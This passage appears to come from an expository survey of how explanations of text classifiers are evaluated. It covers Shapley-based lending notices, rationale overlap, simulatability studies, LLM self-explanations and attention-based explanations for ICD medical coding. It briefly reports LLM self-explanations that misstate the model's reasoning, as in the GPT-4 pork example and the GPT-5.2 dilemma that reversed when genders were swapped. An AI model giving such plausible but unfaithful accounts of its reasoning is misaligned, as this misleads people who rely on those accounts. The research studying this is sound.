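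If they are right, users have to decide what an explanation should claim before they choose a metric. Shanklin and colleagues give an example from US lending, where the law requires banks to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons. Researchers at one bank proposed naming the factors with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit raise an applicant's log odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are 2 each for credit history and credit use, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for inquiries, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the applicant's credit use was misreported, the notice would give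 them no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this notice but make others worse. If a penalty applies whenever at least one of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the notice would omit both.

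## Whether an explanation makes sense and is useful to people

Researchers distinguish between an explanation's plausibility, simulatability and usefulness. When a bank explains why it rejected an application, plausibility is whether the applicant finds the reasons convincing, simulatability is whether the explanation helps them predict how the bank would treat a corrected application, and usefulness is whether it helps them decide sensibly whether to appeal. An explanation can be convincing without helping with either the prediction or the decision. All three properties depend on the reader as well as on the explanation.

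### Overlap with human rationales

Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people to rate explanations. For text, they often use a program instead, which is cheaper. The program compares the words an explanation method picked with human rationales, the words that annotators marked as evidence for the correct label.

Suppose an annotator reads the complaint "the soup was cold and the waiter never came back" and marks "soup was cold" and "waiter never came back" as the rationale, 7 of the 10 words. An explanation method picks "cold" and "waiter never came". All four of these words are in the human rationale, so precision is 1. They cover four of its seven words, so recall is 0.57, and *token F1* is 0.73.

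*Span F1* compares whole passages instead of single words. In DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark, two passages match if the words they share make up more than half of the words that appear in either one. "Waiter never came" matches because it shares three of four words with the annotator's passage, but "cold" doesn't because it shares only one of three. One of the two passages on each side matches, so span F1 is 0.5.

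Attributions need a cut-off here too. Like DeYoung and colleagues, Mihaila based it on the average length of the human rationales, which was 3 tokens for film reviews and 15 for ungrammatical sentences. If the annotator marked only one word of a review, even a perfect ranking will include two words that the annotator didn't mark.

F1 also gives credit for luck. A method that picked four words of the soup complaint at random would get an average token F1 of 0.51, because the annotator marked most of the text. For this reason Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, preferred Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. In the example, the method and the annotator agree on 7 of 10 words (4 that both marked and 3 that neither did), and chance alone would give 4.6:

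$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.46}{1 - 0.46} = 0.44$$

Brandl and Eberle asked four open-weight LLMs to classify texts and then pick out the words that supported the answer. On English film reviews, the kappa for agreement with human rationales was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. It was only 0.12 to 0.17 on news articles about the abuse of vulnerable workers, and 0.12 to 0.24 on evidence about climate claims. The three human annotators also had difficulty with the climate task, and agreed with each other at only 0.36. A low score can therefore mean that people don't share a single rationale for the LLM to match.

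A high score can also be misleading because an explanation can match human annotations without describing how the classifier works. Suppose a film-review classifier labels a review negative if and only if it contains the word "Netflix". It labels "slow, badly acted and now on Netflix" negative. One explanation correctly highlights "Netflix". Another is the sentence "The review is negative because it calls the film slow and badly acted." An annotator would mark "slow, badly acted", so the correct explanation has a token F1 of 0, while the false one, scored by the words it cites, has a token F1 of 1.

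Anyone who had read the review and knew its label could have written the false explanation without access to the classifier. High overlap may show only that a method highlights what people expect. Overlap is evidence about the classifier only if the classifier relies on the same words people do, and users often want an explanation because they don't know whether it does.

Mihaila nevertheless considers agreement with people a more principled measure than deletion tests for high-stakes uses, partly because deletion produces unnatural texts. But overlap with human rationales doesn't measure what deletion tests measure. Both Mihaila and Brandl and Eberle scored explanations only for texts the model had classified correctly, which leaves out the errors, where a model is especially likely to have relied on something an annotator would not mark.

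Overlap is a reasonable target for someone who needs a justification, but the explanation that scored 0 would be more useful to a developer looking for shortcuts the classifier relies on.

### Predicting what the classifier will do

The two explanations of the Netflix classifier lead to different predictions about a new review, "a superb thriller, now on Netflix". Someone who saw the truthful explanation would correctly expect the label "negative", while someone who saw the sensible one would expect "positive". Simulatability tests measure this difference, turning Kim and colleagues' definition of interpretability into an experiment.

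Hase and Bansal (2020) ran two such tests for *Evaluating Explainable AI*, with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. In the *forward* task, participants studied 16 examples with their correct labels and the classifier's predictions. Without looking back at the examples, they then predicted the classifier's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the classifier's output for the same new inputs again.

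In the *counterfactual* task, participants saw an input, its correct label, the classifier's prediction and an edited version of the input. They had to predict the label of the edited version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

Explanations can easily reveal the answer in such tests, as LIME's display does by including the predicted probability. Hase and Bansal therefore never explained the inputs whose labels participants had to predict. They compared each result with accuracy before the explanations, so that improvement from practice with the examples alone would not count as a benefit of the explanations. In the forward task, the classifier was right on half of the inputs and wrong on the other half, so someone who always gave the true label would score 50%. Participants had to answer every item, because a method whose explanations apply to only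 a few cases could otherwise have looked better than it was.

On film-review excerpts, participants predicted 62.7% of the labels correctly before they saw any explanations. The five explanation methods changed this by between −1.9 and +3.8 percentage points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. LIME's gain on text was 1.0 point, with a margin of error of almost 10 points. On a table of personal data with income as the label, LIME produced a statistically significant gain of 11.3 points. The text classifier was a recurrent network, so the results may differ for transformers.

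In one of the failures, the classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive and the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", negative. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct after participants saw the explanations. Anchor, a method that looks for words whose presence nearly guarantees the prediction, had returned "bittersweet", but the edit removed that word, and the rule gives no information about texts without it. LIME had given five words tiny weights, so none of the changes seemed large enough to reverse the label.

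### Language models in place of participants

Studies with people are expensive, and Hase and Bansal's had wide margins of error even with 2,166 responses. Some researchers therefore use an LLM in place of human participants. The LLM reads examples of a classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and then predicts the labels of new texts.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on classifiers of film reviews, news topics, emotions and professions. It compared attributions, written rationales, and lists of concepts found inside the classifier. Explanations improved the predictions only slightly with three of the four LLMs, and this pattern reversed with the fourth.

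The LLMs may have been classifying the texts themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. When one LLM received only a description of the task and the names of the labels, it matched the classifier on more than 70% of texts in several datasets. The classifier was wrong on half of these texts, so an LLM that always gave the correct label would have matched it on only 50%. To exceed 70%, the LLM had to share more than 40% of the classifier's mistakes, without having seen any of its predictions.

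The content of an explanation could make little difference to the LLM's score. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept behind "dentist" with words like "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another method gave "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against the label. The LLM's average score was 0.712 with both. Explanations helped most on emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where the LLM could not solve the task as easily by itself.

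Poché and colleagues showed that replacing the label names with "Class_0" and "Class_1", so that the LLM has to learn from the examples, creates another shortcut. They added a trivial explanation that just names the predicted label, and it scored higher than every real concept method. The LLM could learn from it that "Class_0" meant "surgeon", but not how the classifier recognizes surgeons. They recommend including such a baseline in every test with hidden names, and using more texts that the classifier gets wrong.

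### Decisions made with a classifier's help

People often take a classifier's output as advice and make the final decision themselves. An explanation is useful to them if it improves that decision, for instance by showing when to ignore the advice. Many studies had reported that explanations make human decisions more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that this evidence is weak when the AI is much more accurate than people, because anything that makes people follow it more often will then look useful. In one of the studies, people identified deceptive reviews with 51.1% accuracy on their own and 74.6% with an AI's advice and explanations, but the AI alone reached 87.0%.

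Bansal and colleagues therefore chose texts on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks: judging the sentiment of beer reviews, judging the sentiment of book reviews, and answering questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was a fine-tuned RoBERTa. Some participants saw only its recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the most influential words according to LIME. The AI was right 84% of the time and participants earned a bonus for accuracy above 90%, so they could not earn the bonus by always following the AI.

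On the beer reviews, participants were right 82% of the time without help and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, which was also better than the AI alone. Adding LIME's highlights for the predicted label gave 88%, which was not significantly different. In the other two tasks, explanations also didn't significantly improve accuracy over showing confidence alone.

This average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explaining the predicted label made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects can easily cancel out. For example, if highlights raised accuracy by 1 point on the 42 reviews that the AI got right and lowered it by 5 points on the 8 that it got wrong, overall accuracy would hardly change ($0.84 \times 1 - 0.16 \times 5 = 0.04$ points). Participants relied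 on the AI more but did not get better at telling when to rely on it.

Explanations do not always lead people to over-rely on the AI. On the book reviews, people who saw explanations were about 5 points more accurate when the AI was wrong than people who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes were obvious to human readers, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants learned from them to be sceptical. The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for both labels whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their final decisions were not significantly more accurate.

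The reviews took about 17 seconds each and needed no expertise, so the highlights added little to what participants could see for themselves. The main results also concern accuracy, not speed. Highlights that save a coder from reading a long hospital record might be useful even if they never change the chosen code.

### Reasons that a language model writes for its own answer

A prompted LLM can return a label together with an explanation for it. These self-explanations may come before the label, as step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought), or after it, as a justification. According to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), earlier studies suggest that people find them convincing, but it is unclear whether they accurately describe how the model behaves.

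Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, proposed testing a model's explanations by asking it related questions. GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, and explained that people in Muslim-majority Morocco do not commonly eat pork. This explanation makes sense, but it would mislead a reader into expecting GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there. When asked whether it is, GPT-4 answered "no".

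Their main measure is *simulation precision*. Let $C^*$ be the related questions for which the explanation implies an answer, $h(x')$ the answer a person infers for question $x'$, and $M(x')$ the model's actual answer. Precision is the share of these questions on which the two agree:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\bigl[h(x') = M(x')\bigr]$$

A second measure, *generality*, is higher when the questions in $C^*$ differ more from each other. For example, "humans do not eat meat" implies answers to a wider range of questions than "Muslims do not eat pork". On yes/no questions, precision was about 80% for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Reasoning written before the answer was not substantially more precise than a justification written afterwards.

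Precision alone doesn't show how much the explanation contributed, because people might have guessed many of the answers without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured accuracy both with and without the explanation and divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

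NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 points out of a possible 20, so the NSG is 30%.

Mayne and colleagues converted records from seven datasets into short descriptions, such as a patient's age, symptoms and test results. They asked 18 LLMs, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to classify each one and explain the answer. Five other LLMs then predicted how each of the 18 would classify a similar record that differed in at most two features. The explanations raised the accuracy of these predictions for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11% to 37%).

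This could mean that models' explanations reflect how they make their own decisions, or only that any sensible remarks about heart disease help to predict how an LLM will diagnose it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the other four families showed smaller drops. They conclude that models have some privileged self-knowledge, although most of the benefit remained when another model supplied the explanation.

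Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of self-explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Some of these failures are due to chance, because an LLM can answer the same question differently on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness should allow for this. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even a perfect predictor could reach an NSG of only 78% for the model Qwen3-32B. The measured value was 36%, so randomness was not the main cause.

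The predictors in that study were all LLMs, and people seem to learn less from the same kind of explanation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. When the volunteers saw GPT-4's self-explanations, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. LLM judges' accuracy rose far more on such questions, on average by about 15 points for a strong judge and 31 for a weak one. Although the volunteers were predicting the model's answers rather than making decisions with it, their increased confidence fits Bansal and colleagues' finding that explanations make people rely on an AI without making them better at judging it.

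More fluent wording doesn't seem to make an explanation more useful. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used an attribution method to find the sentence of a passage that most influenced an LLM's answer to a question about it. When that sentence was inserted into a fixed template, an LLM judge predicted the model's answers to other questions 10 to 17 points more accurately. When GPT-4o-mini turned the same evidence into a smoother sentence, the gain was only about 2 points. The smoother sentence had to be concise, so it may have left out useful details. Chain of thought helped most, raising accuracy by 18 to 24 points. But one model's reasoning also helped to predict other models' answers, so much of what the judge learned was probably about the passage rather than the model.

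None of this directly shows which words produced a label. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used consistency checks, such as asking a model to redact the words that matter for its answer and then testing whether it can still classify the redacted text. The results depended so much on the model and the task that the paper advises against trusting self-explanations in general.

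Brandl and Eberle masked the words that LLMs had picked as their reasons for classifying film reviews and news articles. This reduced the models' preference for the correct answer at least as much as masking the words that people had picked, so the self-chosen words did affect the models' output. Masking them also had a larger effect than masking the words ranked highest by two gradient-based attribution methods, especially for the first few words masked. But this comparison favored the self-chosen words, because Brandl and Eberle had ordered them by how much masking them changed the output, while the words from the attribution methods were masked in the order those methods ranked them. Masking the self-chosen words in random order had a weaker effect. The attribution methods also gave high scores to the special marker at the start of the input, which the model may need but which means nothing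 to a reader.

An LLM's explanation of a different classifier can be much worse. In *Understanding Transformer-based Classifications of Medical Text* (Zhou, Saha and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o used repeated masking to try to identify the words behind a BERT-type model's classifications of medical articles. Deleting the words it chose lowered the classifier's score by an average of 0.03, compared with 0.22 for SHAP and 0.23 for integrated gradients.

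### Different rankings of the same explanations

The best explanation by one of these standards is often not the best by another. In Bansal and colleagues' study, 63% of the people who saw expert-written explanations for the law-school questions said the AI's assistance had helped them, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence, but the two groups were almost equally accurate. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how precise GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations were and how plausible people judged them to be. They warn that training models to write explanations people approve of may therefore not make the explanations more precise.

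Hase and Bansal also asked their participants how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did", on a scale from 1 to 7. These are the results for film reviews:

| Method | What it shows | Average rating | Change in prediction accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Words with weights | 4.78 | +1.0 |
| Composite | All four other kinds of explanation | 4.47 | +3.8 |
| Prototype | A similar training example | 4.45 | +3.7 |
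| Anchor | Words that nearly guarantee the label | 3.86 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | Edits that reverse the label | 3.85 | −1.9 |

LIME has the highest rating but only the fourth-largest gain. The differences are too small and uncertain to rank the methods. A separate analysis of individual answers also found no evidence that participants did better after seeing explanations they had rated highly.

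Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) found a clearer conflict in a study of transformer classifiers, *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*. They explained the predictions of three programs that try to recognize text written by ChatGPT, a task they chose because people have few intuitions about which words suggest that a machine wrote a text. Participants predicted a detector's decisions before and after seeing explanations from SHAP, LIME or Anchor, and rated how useful the explanations were.

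SHAP helped participants most and did best on the automated tests of faithfulness. One of these tests mixed sentences by people and by ChatGPT in one document and checked whether the top-scoring word came from a sentence of the type the detector had predicted. Participants rated LIME the most useful, but they became worse at predicting the detector's output after seeing LIME's explanations. Both methods present their results as words with scores, so the format is unlikely to explain why participants preferred LIME to SHAP.

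## Explaining classifiers that assign many labels

The detectors of machine-written text assign one of two labels, while a medical coding system has thousands of labels and often assigns a dozen or more to the same record. These labels are codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) for diagnoses and procedures, which hospitals use for billing and statistics. Most research on the task uses discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, an open collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital.

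Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, counted an average of 1,485 tokens and 15.9 codes per summary, and 8,922 different codes in total. Explaining every code for an average summary therefore takes 1,485 × 8,922 attribution scores, or about 13 million. Explaining only the assigned codes still takes about 24,000. The newer US version of the classification has more than 140,000 codes.

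How much computation these scores take depends on the method. Leaving out each token in turn takes 1,486 runs of the classifier however many codes there are, because each run recalculates all 8,922 probabilities. Gradients need a separate backward calculation for each code. LIME and KernelSHAP take too many resources for ICD coding, according to *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025).

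### When one label depends on another

Suppose a system reads a note that contains "metformin", a diabetes drug, and "creatinine", a blood marker of kidney function. It first assigns the code for diabetes if "metformin" occurs. It then starts the probability of kidney disease at 0.1 and adds 0.3 for "creatinine" and 0.5 if it has assigned diabetes, which gives 0.9. Leaving words out and computing Shapley values both assign 0.5 to "metformin" and 0.3 to "creatinine".

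A second system skips the first step and adds the 0.5 directly for "metformin". It gives kidney disease the same probability as the first system for every note, so any method that only changes the words will produce identical attributions for the two. But suppose a coder removes the diabetes code because this patient takes metformin for another condition. The probability of kidney disease falls to 0.4 if the first system recalculates, but stays at 0.9 in the second. A coder who knew only that "metformin" contributed 0.5 could not have predicted which would happen.

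Systems like the first are called classifier chains. *Shapley Chains* (2023) treats each earlier label as an extra feature and separates an input's direct contribution from the part that passes through other labels. In the example, "metformin" would have a direct contribution of zero and an indirect one of 0.5. A feature can reach the fourth label in a chain by seven indirect paths, one for each combination of the three earlier labels. Each further label roughly doubles that number, so it would be impossible to list the paths for thousands of codes.

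Most transformer classifiers calculate all the labels at the same time from one shared encoder, so no label feeds into another as it would in a classifier chain. Labels can still affect each other through training. If many patients with kidney disease also have diabetes, the network may learn an internal signal for "diabetic patient" and use it to predict both labels. Evidence of diabetes in the text then raises the predicted probability of kidney disease, even though correcting the diabetes label would not change that probability.

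Beckh and colleagues found signs of such associations in a transformer trained on MIMIC-III. The highlighted evidence for depressive disorder included "anxiety" as well as "depression", and elsewhere the highlights included drugs along with the conditions they treat, such as "acyclovir" with "shingles". A drug can be reasonable evidence, though doctors prescribe many drugs for more than one condition. The highlights don't show whether the transformer linked the drug to the code directly or through a signal it shares with other codes. Finding out would require examining or changing the transformer's internal vectors.

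Some codes also depend on what the record does not mention. The code E11.9 means type 2 diabetes without complications, so part of the reason for assigning it is the absence of any complication in the record, which highlighting words cannot show.

### Rare codes and long records

A small share of the codes accounts for most of the data. Mullenbach and colleagues calculate that a system that predicted the 500 most common codes perfectly, and no others, would have a micro-F1 of 0.842 but a macro-F1 of 0.052. With perfect precision, that micro-F1 corresponds to a recall of 73%, so the 500 codes make up nearly three quarters of all assignments. The remaining 8,400 or so average roughly 25 training summaries each, and many have far fewer.

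When a label has few training examples, a classifier can easily mistake a coincidence for a sign of the disease. If three of the five patients with a rare condition arrived by helicopter, the classifier may treat "helicopter" as evidence of the condition. An explanation that highlights the word looks absurd to a medical coder, but it may still be faithful to how the classifier made its prediction.

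Document length causes a different problem. Mullenbach and colleagues cut documents off after 2,500 tokens. BERT accepts only 512, so transformer systems have to split a discharge summary into segments. The summary is also only part of the patient's chart. Charts that professional coders annotated for hospital billing averaged 19,372 tokens, though 87% of the evidence was in discharge summaries. For billing physicians' services, the share was only 28%. If the decisive passage is in a note that the classifier never received, a faithful explanation can only point to other text.

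### Label-wise attention

A standard BERT classifier has one set of attention weights for all labels, while label-wise attention gives each label its own set. Mullenbach and colleagues introduced label-wise attention to medical coding with CAML, a convolutional network. Later transformer systems such as PLM-ICD put a similar layer on top of their encoder.

CAML first replaces each word with an embedding of 100 numbers. A filter then slides along the text and turns every window of ten words into a vector $h_n$ of 50 numbers. These vectors are the same for all codes. Each code $\ell$ also has a learned vector $u_\ell$, and the dot products of $u_\ell$ with the windows determine the attention weights:

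$$\alpha_{\ell,n} = \frac{\exp(u_\ell^{\top} h_n)}{\sum_m \exp(u_\ell^{\top} h_m)}$$

The weighted average of the windows is the code's own summary of the document, and logistic regression turns it into a probability:

$$v_\ell = \sum_n \alpha_{\ell,n}\, h_n, \qquad \hat{y}_\ell = \sigma(\beta_\ell^{\top} v_\ell + b_\ell)$$

For example, a record might have only three windows, "history of asthma", "blood cultures positive" and "discharged home". If the dot products for the asthma code are 3, 0 and 0, its attention weights are 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. If those for a sepsis code are 0, 2 and 0, its weights are 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11. CAML explains each code by returning the passage with the largest weight for that code. This takes no extra computation, and different codes can have different passages.

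However, a window's weight is only one of two factors in its effect on the logit. Substituting the first formula of the second line into the other shows that the window adds $\alpha_{\ell,n} \times \beta_\ell^{\top} h_n$, and the second factor can be negative. If the first window had been "no history of asthma" and its second factor were −2, it would lower the logit by 1.8 and still be chosen as the explanation for the asthma code. Other weights could also give the same probability. Brunner and colleagues' argument about BERT applies here, with even more freedom to vary the weights, because each summary $v_\ell$ averages about 1,485 vectors with only 50 entries each.

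### One physician's ratings

To test the explanations, Mullenbach and colleagues took 100 predicted codes and used four methods to extract a passage for each. Every passage consisted of the four-word phrase the method ranked highest, plus five words on either side. A physician who did not know which method had produced each passage marked those that adequately explained the code, and could mark some as highly informative.

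| Source of the passage | Informative, out of 100 | Highly informative, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention | 46 | 22 |
| Word overlap with the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| Weights of a logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

CAML did better than the other two trained models, but with 100 codes and one rater the differences are uncertain. A method that searches the record for words from the code's official description, without using a classifier, did about as well as CAML. The test favored this method by leaving out cases in which it found no matching word, about 12% of the total. Even so, its ratings show that a method can satisfy a physician without using the classifier. CAML's ratings are therefore evidence that it finds relevant text, but not that its attention shows why it assigned the code.

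Word matching also fails in obvious ways. For systolic heart failure, it returned a passage about normal systolic pressure in the pulmonary artery. CAML returned a passage about a leaking heart valve, which the physician also rejected. Only the logistic regression found the highly informative passage, which was about "systolic dysfunction".

Later researchers used more raters. *Medical Codes Prediction from Clinical Notes* (2022) describes a test with one group of annotators who had coding expertise and another who did not. Kim and Deng (2022), in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans*, concluded that using a coding system with explanations still takes a professional coder's skills, even when the system predicts codes more accurately than human coders.

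### Evidence from professional coders

Asking experts to rate every new method is slow, so Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023), in *MDACE*, hired professional coders to mark the evidence for each code once, which lets others score explanations automatically. The coders annotated 302 charts for hospital billing and 52 of the same charts for physicians' billing. For hospital billing they marked *sufficient* evidence, stopping once they could justify the code, while for physicians' billing they tried to mark all the evidence.

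Coders naturally mark only sufficient evidence, which complicates scoring. If a record mentions "hypertension" four times and the coder marked only the first, a method that highlights all four has a precision of 0.25. Cheng and colleagues therefore also report scores that ignore position and compare only the words. These scores can count false matches, such as "hr" for "hour" with "hr" for "heart rate".

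The coders often disagreed at first. On three charts that two coders annotated separately, Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.53 for hospital billing and 0.24 for physicians' billing. After they discussed their differences, α rose to 0.97 and 0.96. Many disagreements were only about which of several mentions to mark, so the initial figures exaggerate the problem. The later figures don't measure how well the coders agree when working independently, because they were calculated after the discussion.

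Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, used this dataset to compare attention with other attribution methods on a modified PLM-ICD. They also proposed a new method, AttInGrad, which multiplies a code's attention weight for a token by the length of the token's gradient times its embedding:

$$\text{score}_{\ell,n} = \alpha_{\ell,n} \cdot \left\lVert x_n \odot \frac{\partial f_\ell}{\partial x_n} \right\rVert_2$$

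The table gives token F1 against the coders' evidence on the 61 test summaries. The figures after ± are standard deviations over three training runs for the first three rows and ten for the others. EffectiveCAN is a convolutional classifier with label-wise attention.

| Classifier | Explanation | Token F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CAML | Attention | 21.4 ± 12.0 |
| EffectiveCAN | Attention | 36.2 ± 0.6 |
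| EffectiveCAN, trained on marked evidence | Attention | 43.0 ± 0.2 |
| PLM-ICD | Attention | 36.6 ± 5.3 |
| PLM-ICD | Gradient times input | 31.6 ± 1.2 |
| PLM-ICD | Integrated gradients | 31.9 ± 3.2 |
| PLM-ICD | AttInGrad | 41.5 ± 3.2 |
| PLM-ICD, trained on marked evidence | Attention | 42.2 ± 3.7 |
| PLM-ICD, trained on marked evidence | Gradient times input | 32.0 ± 1.4 |

Attention matched the coders' marked evidence better than gradients did, but it varied much more between training runs. Edin and colleagues traced much of this variation to tokens without letters or digits, such as punctuation. These make up 32% of the tokens in the summaries but only 6% of those in the marked evidence, yet they often received high attention. Explanations scored worse in runs that had more of these tokens among their top five. Setting these tokens' scores to zero raised the F1 of attention from 36.5%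 to 40.2%.

The likely reason is that transformers mix context across positions, which also makes them hard to explain in general. Edin and colleagues hypothesize that the encoder can store information about a diagnosis at the position of a nearby comma, where the attention layer reads it. They suggest that this position can change from run to run because training doesn't penalize one position more than another. If they are right, a weight on a comma accurately shows what the last layer used, but it is useless to a medical coder.

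Training on marked evidence adds a penalty when a code's attention weights differ from the passages that coders marked. This improved attention-based explanations by about 6 points, but the F1 of gradient-based explanations hardly changed (31.6% to 32.0%). If the classifier had learned to use the same evidence as people, the gradients should also have matched the coders better. Edin and colleagues suspect that the training mostly brings attention weights closer to the coders' marks without changing which words the classifier relies on. They argue for putting faithfulness first, because when a prediction rests on irrelevant words, an explanation can look convincing only by leaving those words out.

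AttInGrad did better than attention alone on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so its advantage extends beyond plausibility. It did slightly worse than plain gradient times input on sufficiency.

### How close is close enough for a coder

An explanation with an F1 of about 42% may still be useful, since a coder may only need to know where to look. Beckh and colleagues used AttInGrad on two of these PLM-ICD models, one trained on marked evidence and one not, and sorted the explanations by how closely they matched the coder's evidence. An exact match had the same tokens as the evidence. A proximate match overlapped every marked passage and had no token more than ten tokens away from the evidence. For the model trained on marked evidence, about 80% of the 586 cases had at least one correct token. The researchers checked the remaining cases by hand and judged that about half still had the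 right meaning, because the model had picked another mention of the same condition.

These results are encouraging for a tool that directs a coder's attention. But in 212 of the 586 cases, the first model had not assigned the code. The cases also exclude every code that it assigned wrongly, because coders mark no evidence for codes that do not apply. A convincing passage for a wrong code may lead the coder to accept it, and the test cannot detect this. Beckh and colleagues ask researchers to report at least the number of wrongly assigned codes.

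Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, built a second dataset from newer records with ICD-10 codes. Medical professionals marked 5,391 passages in 150 discharge summaries, about 36 per document, compared with 14 in MDACE. The dataset covers 989 of the 7,942 codes in those records, so it provides little evidence about explanations of rare codes. The table shows token F1 against the marked passages.

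| Source of the rationale | Token F1, same position (%) | Token F1, any position (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 30.1 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 27.8 | 35.0 |
| Medical terms linked to codes | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| PLM-ICD, attention | 4.3 | 8.8 |
| CAML, attention | 3.1 | 6.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that attention-based rationales do not align with human explanations, but part of the gap comes from the length of the rationales. They took the 200 tokens with the most attention for each code, while the annotators had marked only about 13, so even a rationale containing all 13 would have a precision of 0.07 and an F1 of about 12%. In a separate comparison on the 50 most common codes, they used 50 tokens. The highest possible F1 is then about 42%, if the annotators again marked about 13 tokens per code. PLM-ICD reached 8.1% and Gemini 29.4%. Attention therefore matched the annotators less well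 than Gemini did, though the gap is smaller than it appears in the main table.

The same 200 tokens did contain much of the information PLM-ICD uses. When Li and colleagues kept only those tokens, 11–16% of the text, the precision of the model's top predictions fell by 10% on the version with 50 codes and by 25% on the full set. A comparison with 200 random tokens would show how much of the remaining precision is due to choosing tokens by attention.

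### Whether a second model can explain the first

Gemini had an easier task than PLM-ICD. The researchers gave it a code and asked for passages in the record that supported that code, so it didn't have to choose the code or explain how any classifier had chosen it. Its answer is what Miller calls a justification, which may be all a coder needs to defend a bill. For the hypertension code, adding five annotated examples to the prompt raised the F1 for matching words in any position from 32% to 66%.

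Deleting Gemini's passages and rerunning PLM-ICD would test whether they also explain PLM-ICD's decision. Li and colleagues measured faithfulness only for the attention-based rationales, so they did not test the rationales that people would find most convincing. There is reason to doubt that Gemini's passages explain the decision, because when Zhou and colleagues deleted the words that GPT-4o had chosen as the basis of another classifier's decisions, that classifier's score barely changed.

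A second model has a better claim to explain the first if it learns from the first one's outputs. Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, trained 8,922 linear models, one per code, to reproduce the probabilities of DR-CAML, a version of CAML that also uses the official code descriptions. The linear models were not trained on the true codes. Unlike a LIME model, each one applies to all documents.

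The paper calls the linear models "quite faithful", but it compares only outputs, so it measures fidelity rather than faithfulness. The linear models' outputs had a correlation of 0.79 with DR-CAML's. The area under the ROC curve, the chance that the linear models score a code DR-CAML assigned above one it did not, was 0.995. With thousands of codes, even that leaves many errors, since 0.5% of the unassigned codes, about 45 per document, could outrank a typical assigned one. When Wood-Doughty and colleagues turned the scores into yes-or-no decisions, the micro-F1 against DR-CAML's decisions was only 0.42. They attribute this partly to their cut-off of 0.5, because the linear outputs are not true probabilities.

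A program that imitated an expert's ratings judged 65 of 99 passages from the linear models informative, but only 48 of those picked out by DR-CAML's own attention. The linear stand-ins' explanations were therefore more convincing than DR-CAML's, even though the stand-ins often assigned different codes. Wood-Doughty and colleagues suggest checking whether the two models agree on a prediction before using one to explain the other. This catches the obvious failures, but two models can still reach the same prediction in different ways, as with the surrogate that checked for a city name instead of "Reuters".

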